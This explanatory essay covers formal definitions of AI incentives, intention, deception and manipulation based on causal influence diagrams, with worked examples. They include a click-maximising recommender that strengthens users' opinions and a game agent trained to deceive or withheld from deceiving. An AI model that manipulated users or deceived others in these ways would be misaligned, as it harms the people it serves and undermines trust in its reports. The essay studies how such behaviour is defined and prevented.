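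Suppose the loyal member has nine colleagues, and only three of them could have influenced the false report. If loyal members never make mistakes, there must be two confederates, and at least one of them must be among these three. That leaves 21 of the 36 possible pairs. If these pairs are equally likely, each of the three has an 8 in 21 chance of being a confederate, or 38%, and each of the other six has a 3 in 21 chance, or 14%. Before the false report, a loyal member who assumed there were two confederates would have given every colleague a 22% chance.

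Antos and Pfeffer also claim that members with these patterns are more susceptible to being confederates, even before anyone finds a false report. The diagram alone doesn't support this. A member who can influence many decisions would do more damage as a confederate, but is more likely to be one only if the agency's enemies prefer to recruit people in such positions.

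## When influence is intended or deceptive

A pattern in a diagram shows that A can gain by influencing B, but not whether A intends that influence or whether B ends up believing something false. Both questions now matter for software that gives people advice. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that the user can't see. It builds on an experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed people's beliefs during everyday requests for advice, at least in the short term. The newer study uses the same measure to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation protects users.

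Good advice changes beliefs too, so to call a change manipulation under this definition, one also has to know what the system was steering towards. Researchers know this if they gave the system a hidden objective. Otherwise, they have to infer it from how the influence benefits the system, and causal influence diagrams offer a way to do this.

### Incentives to control a variable

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) examines which variables a decision-maker has reason to control. In one example, an algorithm chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some are more appealing than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want posts that suit the user, but they don't want the algorithm to change the user's opinions to make clicks easier to predict.

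Suppose the algorithm can show calm posts, which leave the user's opinions moderate, or heated posts, which make them strong. A user with moderate opinions clicks on 4 calm posts a day or 3 heated ones. A user with strong opinions clicks on 7 calm posts or 6 heated ones. Calm posts therefore bring 4 clicks and heated posts bring 6, so the algorithm shows heated posts.

To find out how much of this comes through opinions, imagine that the user sees the heated posts but keeps the opinions that calm posts would have left. Clicks then fall from 6 to 3. Everitt and colleagues write U_{X_d} for the utility the agent would get if a variable X took the value it would have had under another decision d, while everything else stayed the same. There is an *instrumental control incentive* on X if, for every optimal decision rule π* and some information q that the agent may have, there is a decision d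 for which

E_π*[U_{X_d} | q] ≠ E_π*[U | q]

A diagram allows a control incentive on X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision to X and on to one of the agent's utility nodes. Without such a path, either the decision can't change X or changing X can't affect the utility. If there is such a path, letting every node on it copy the one before it creates the incentive. The agent then gets 1 by choosing 1, but would get 0 if X behaved as though the agent had chosen 0.

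An earlier definition of incentives counted every variable that an agent would benefit from controlling, whether or not it could. By that definition, as Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, a chess program would always have an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. The newer test excludes this case, as well as the opinions the user held before seeing any posts, since these affect clicks but the algorithm can't change them.

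### Means and side effects

Suppose heated posts also keep the user awake, but tired people click as much as rested ones. The algorithm's best policy predictably disrupts the user's sleep, but the algorithm has no incentive to control sleep because no path leads from sleep to clicks. The lost sleep is a side effect, unlike the user's strong opinions, which are a means of getting clicks.

Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to influence opinions by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks. In the example, the model predicts 4 clicks for calm posts and 3 for heated ones, so the algorithm shows calm posts. But this removes only the incentive to change opinions. If people with moderate opinions already preferred heated posts, the algorithm would still show those posts, and opinions would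 shift as a side effect.

The redesign also depends on the model. Carey and colleagues warn that its predictions mustn't include the effect of earlier posts, and suggest training it on people who have each seen only one post. They add that the lack of an incentive on a variable means little if another variable can act as a proxy for it. If people's moods rose and fell with their opinions, for instance, an incentive to change moods could lead to the same posts as an incentive to change opinions.

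A control incentive doesn't have to be an aim either. Suppose instead that heated posts would get 8 clicks if the user's opinions stayed moderate, but the posts strengthen those opinions, which puts the user off and reduces clicks to 6. The algorithm still shows heated posts because calm ones get only 4. Under the definition, any difference between 8 and 6 is enough for a control incentive, so the algorithm has an incentive to control opinions even though changing them reduces its clicks.

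Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed a definition of intention in 2018 that separates these cases, and Hammond and colleagues adapted it to games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. It imagines that the outcome will happen whatever the agent does. If some alternative would then be at least as good for the agent, the outcome was the reason for its choice. More exactly, an agent that does d intends an outcome Y only if Y belongs to a set of variables Z for which

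EU(d) ≤ max over alternatives d′ of EU(d′, with Z fixed at its value under d)

and no variable can be dropped from Z without making this false. The action must also be able to produce the outcome, and the agent must do at least as well with that outcome as with any other that the action might produce.

In the original example, if the user's opinions were going to be strong anyway, calm posts would get 7 clicks and heated ones only 6. The algorithm therefore intends to make opinions strong. The table compares this with the case where strong opinions reduce clicks and a case where they make no difference:

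| Clicks per day | Strong opinions add clicks | Strong opinions cost clicks | Opinions don't affect clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm posts, moderate opinions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Calm posts, strong opinions | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Heated posts, moderate opinions | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Heated posts, strong opinions | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Incentive to control opinions? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intention to make them strong? | Yes | No | No |

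Hammond and colleagues apply the definition to two robots. One goes on patrol when it sees the other moving quickly, and its patrol obstructs the other robot. If the patrolling robot's own payoff were guaranteed, it would have no reason to patrol, so it intends only that payoff, and the obstruction is a side effect.

An agent can still be to blame for something it didn't intend. Hammond and colleagues adapt a measure of blame that starts from how much an action raises the chance of an outcome, and reduces this if the alternative would have been worse for the agent. In the robot example, moving quickly raises the chance of breaking an item from 0 to 1/3. Moving slowly would have been no worse for the robot, so its degree of blame is the full 1/3.

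### When the user makes decisions too

The recommender example represents the user as a set of chance nodes, with fixed probabilities of forming opinions and clicking on posts. No other agent's decision lies between the algorithm and its reward, so the only pattern in the diagram is direct effect. If clicking is instead represented as the user's decision, and the posts affect the user's payoff from clicking, the same influence counts as manipulation in Pfeffer and Gal's sense.

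The choice between the two diagrams can also change the prediction. Suppose one in four stories in a news app is important, and the editor marks exactly those as urgent. A reader gains 2 by opening an important story and loses 1 by opening any other. Readers open the urgent stories and ignore the rest, gaining an average of 0.5 per story.

Now an algorithm that earns reward for every story opened replaces the editor. If readers are chance nodes that always open stories marked urgent, the algorithm does best to mark every story urgent, and readers open them all. If readers are decision-makers who know about the change, they realise that the label is no longer informative. Opening a story would bring them an average of ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25, so they open nothing.

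Hammond and colleagues' *causal games* can represent both outcomes in one model. The arrows in a MAID only have to represent the probabilities correctly, so an arrow from smoke to fire works as well as one from fire to smoke. In a causal game, every arrow has to run from cause to effect, so the diagram also predicts what will happen if someone outside the game sets the value of a node.

The test for strategic reliance gives a decision an extra parent that stands for its decision rule. Causal games can add such a parent to every node. For a chance node, it stands for the node's probability table. Arrows between these extra nodes show which rules an agent takes into account when choosing its own. In the news app, an arrow runs from the rule for labelling stories to the readers' rule for opening them.

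An outside change can be one of two kinds. A *post-policy* intervention changes a node after the agents have settled on their policies, so nobody adapts to it. A *pre-policy* intervention changes a rule, and the other agents know about it when they choose their policies. As Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Agents*, agents may then adapt their policies to the change. If someone secretly marks every story as urgent, readers open them all and lose 0.25 per story. If readers hear about it first, they open none. The two cases differ in what the agents know, though events within the game can happen in the same order in both.

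The hiring game gives a similar contrast. Suppose half of the workers are hard-working and all of them have to go to university, but the company doesn't know about the requirement. In the equilibrium where nobody would otherwise study, the company could have any policy towards graduates, since it expects to see none. The workers' average payoff then ranges from −1.5, if the company rejects graduates, to 3.5, if it hires them. (Hammond and colleagues list only these two extremes.) If the company knows that everybody has to go, it hires them all, and the average is 3.5. Hammond and colleagues also consider a lottery that sends a random half of the workers to university, with the company's knowledge. A degree is then no evidence of temperament, so the company hires everyone and the average is 4.25.

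Some agents may know about a change while others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework so that each agent responds only to the interventions it can see. If only half of the app's readers hear about the new labels, those readers stop opening stories and the rest open all of them.

A *structural* causal game also moves all randomness into separate nodes, one for each original node. The values of these separate nodes, together with the strategies, determine the values of all the original nodes. This makes it possible to work out what would have happened to a particular person, such as whether a worker who skipped university would have done better by going. The definitions of control incentives and intention rely on this because they compare what a user did with what the same user would have done with different opinions.

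Hammond and colleagues noted in 2023 that work on control incentives had covered only one agent making one decision, and they left extending it to games for future work. An analyst can work around this limit by fixing every other agent's strategy, which turns those agents into chance nodes. But the analysis then leaves out how those agents would respond, as when readers stop trusting the label.

### A definition of deception

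Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues used structural causal games to define deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). The definition follows a philosophical one, in which to deceive is to cause somebody, intentionally, to hold a false belief that one doesn't hold oneself. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as three conditions. Agent A deceives agent B about a proposition if:

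- A intentionally causes B's decision;
- B believes the proposition, and it is false;
- A doesn't believe the proposition.

The definitions of belief and intention refer only to behaviour, so one can apply them without looking inside an agent. B believes a proposition if B acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently on observing that it was false. Much as with the recommender, A intends an outcome if A would be willing to switch to some other policy once the outcome was guaranteed.

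Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game between two players, A and B. A is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only A knows which. A defends or retreats, and B sees A's choice and decides whether to attack. B gets 1 for attacking a weak opponent or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. A gets 2 if B doesn't attack, plus 1 if A defends when strong or retreats when weak.

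In one equilibrium, A always defends and B attacks only if A retreats. When A is weak, it gets a payoff of 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because B would attack.

All three conditions hold when A is weak. B holds back, as it would if it had seen that A was strong, and it would have attacked on seeing that A was weak. By the behavioural test, B therefore believes that A is strong, which is false. A intends B to hold back, because if B were certain not to attack, a weak A would rather retreat and get 3. Finally, A doesn't believe that it is strong. (Sahbane and colleagues print "weak" at this point, but the third condition concerns the proposition that B wrongly believes.)

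Yet A's behaviour doesn't change B's estimate. B knows that A always defends, so seeing A defend leaves the probability that A is strong at 90%, and B would have held back even without a signal. A has kept B from finding out whether A is strong, which many people would call concealment. The conditions, as Sahbane and colleagues state them, require A to cause B's decision but don't require A to cause B's false belief.

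The test for belief also has odd results. A knows its type but defends in either case, so by this test A has no belief about whether it is strong. This doesn't change the verdict on A, because the third condition requires only that A not believe the falsehood. The condition therefore also covers people who say whatever works without caring whether it is true.

It matters more when B is the person with no belief. Suppose a doctor tells a patient a comforting lie about a diagnosis, and the patient would have acted the same way after hearing the truth. By the behavioural test, the patient has no belief about the diagnosis, so the doctor hasn't deceived them.

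The definition separates deception from the other kinds of influence in the patterns. A principal who offers a higher rate intentionally causes the worker's effort, but the worker knows the rate and believes nothing false. In signalling, the able applicant who buys a certificate leads the employer to a true belief.

### Early experiments in training honest agents

In 2023, Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of training an agent not to deceive. Path-specific objectives remove the arrow from A's decision to B's during training, so that A can't learn to benefit from influencing B. Shielding keeps the arrow but checks each better-performing policy for deception before adopting it. They compared both methods with ordinary training and kept B's strategy fixed throughout.

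In the war game, ordinary training led A to defend every time, while the other two methods led it to retreat when weak. Honesty lowers A's average payoff from 2.9 to 2.8 and raises B's from 0.9 to 1.

A second game showed the difference between the methods. A sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and reports a number to B, who bets on what A saw. A usually gains if B is right. But in one round out of ten, A would gain more if B bet on the next number up (or on 0, if the number is 2). Even if A lies in those rounds, B does best to follow A's reports, since the reports are still right 90% of the time.

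With the arrow removed, A's report had no effect on A's utility, so A learned nothing. With shielding, A learned to report the true number every time. More generally, Sahbane and colleagues point out that an agent trained not to influence people at all, as in the first method, also won't teach, persuade or coordinate with them.

They present this as a proof of concept. Both games have a single step and are simple enough to solve by hand. The shield checks every possible situation, which would take too long in a large problem, and it must start from a policy already known to be safe. It checks for false beliefs about only one proposition, which the designer specifies, so A could still learn to mislead B about something else.

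### Manipulation in the everyday sense

In everyday use, "manipulation" is a criticism, unlike Pfeffer and Gal's technical term. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe four features that a definition might draw on: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. They suggest using control incentives to analyse the first. These incentives depend partly on what a system can do, since a system that can easily influence people will more often have a reason to try than one that barely affects them.

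Cases with the same pattern can differ on the other three features:

| Case | Pattern | Intended? | Hidden from B? | Is B worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A principal raises the rate to get more work | Manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| A creditor files a lawsuit to make a debtor pay | Manipulation | Yes | No | Yes |
| A parent tells a child who wants to move away how lonely they will be | Manipulation | Yes | No | Often |
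| A weak player defends to avoid an attack | Signalling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An algorithm changes opinions to get clicks | Direct effect, if the user is a chance node | Yes | Usually | Often |

Most people wouldn't call the principal's offer manipulative, although it fits the technical pattern. They might well call the last two cases manipulative, even though neither fits. But influence that fits the pattern can also be hidden, as when Alice secretly poisons Bob's tree.

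The parent's guilt trip is a problem for definitions that rely on covertness. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, note that the most influential view of manipulation treats it as hidden influence, but that people can manipulate others emotionally without hiding anything. They still accept covertness as a useful proxy, because more covert influence is more manipulative on average. The definition in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* would not cover the guilt trip, since the child can see exactly what the parent wants.

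### Inferring intention from behaviour

Intention matters in law as well as in everyday judgement. Franklin and colleagues discuss a draft of the European Union's AI Act that banned manipulative techniques used "purposefully". But a system's behaviour may not show its purpose. In all three versions of the recommender example, the algorithm shows heated posts and gets 6 clicks, when calm posts would have got 4, but only the first version involves an intention to change opinions.

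To tell the versions apart, a researcher has to change how the posts affect people, for example by retraining the algorithm on people whose strong opinions won't shift. The algorithm would then switch to calm posts in the first version but keep showing heated ones in the other two. This is harder than watching the algorithm and requires some knowledge of the causes involved. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis also requires this knowledge, but add that designers often have it because they chose the system's objective.

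Retraining also raises the question of which system has the intention. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. An algorithm that no longer learns would keep showing heated posts to people with fixed opinions, so on this view it isn't an agent by itself, though the algorithm together with its training process might be. Carroll and colleagues instead say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. An algorithm that has learned by trial and error to show heated posts might not meet that criterion, even if retraining would change what it does.

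Whether influence is intended also depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. Compared with showing calm posts, the algorithm in the first version intends to make opinions strong. But if the only alternative is heated videos, which change opinions just as much but get 5 clicks, the change in opinions isn't intended, because guaranteeing strong opinions wouldn't make the videos any better.

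The diagram can represent the agent's own view of the world, as in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work, or a description that all the agents share, as in Hammond and colleagues' work. Hammond and colleagues think the shared description may suit an outside judge better. The two approaches can give different results when an agent is mistaken. A candidate who wears a blue tie, wrongly thinking that the employer likes blue, is trying to influence the employer. But in a diagram of how the employer really decides, the tie has no effect for the candidate to intend.

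*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests imputing intention from the designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the system's foreseeable effects, instead of looking for it in the system's behaviour. It notes that this becomes more complicated when a system acts independently of its designers. These sources can give different answers for the recommender. The designers may have wanted only clicks, and the user only something interesting to read, but the company could have foreseen that heated posts would change people's opinions. Foreseeability is closer to negligence than to intention, so it could also make the company responsible for the user's lost sleep, which the algorithm had no incentive to cause.
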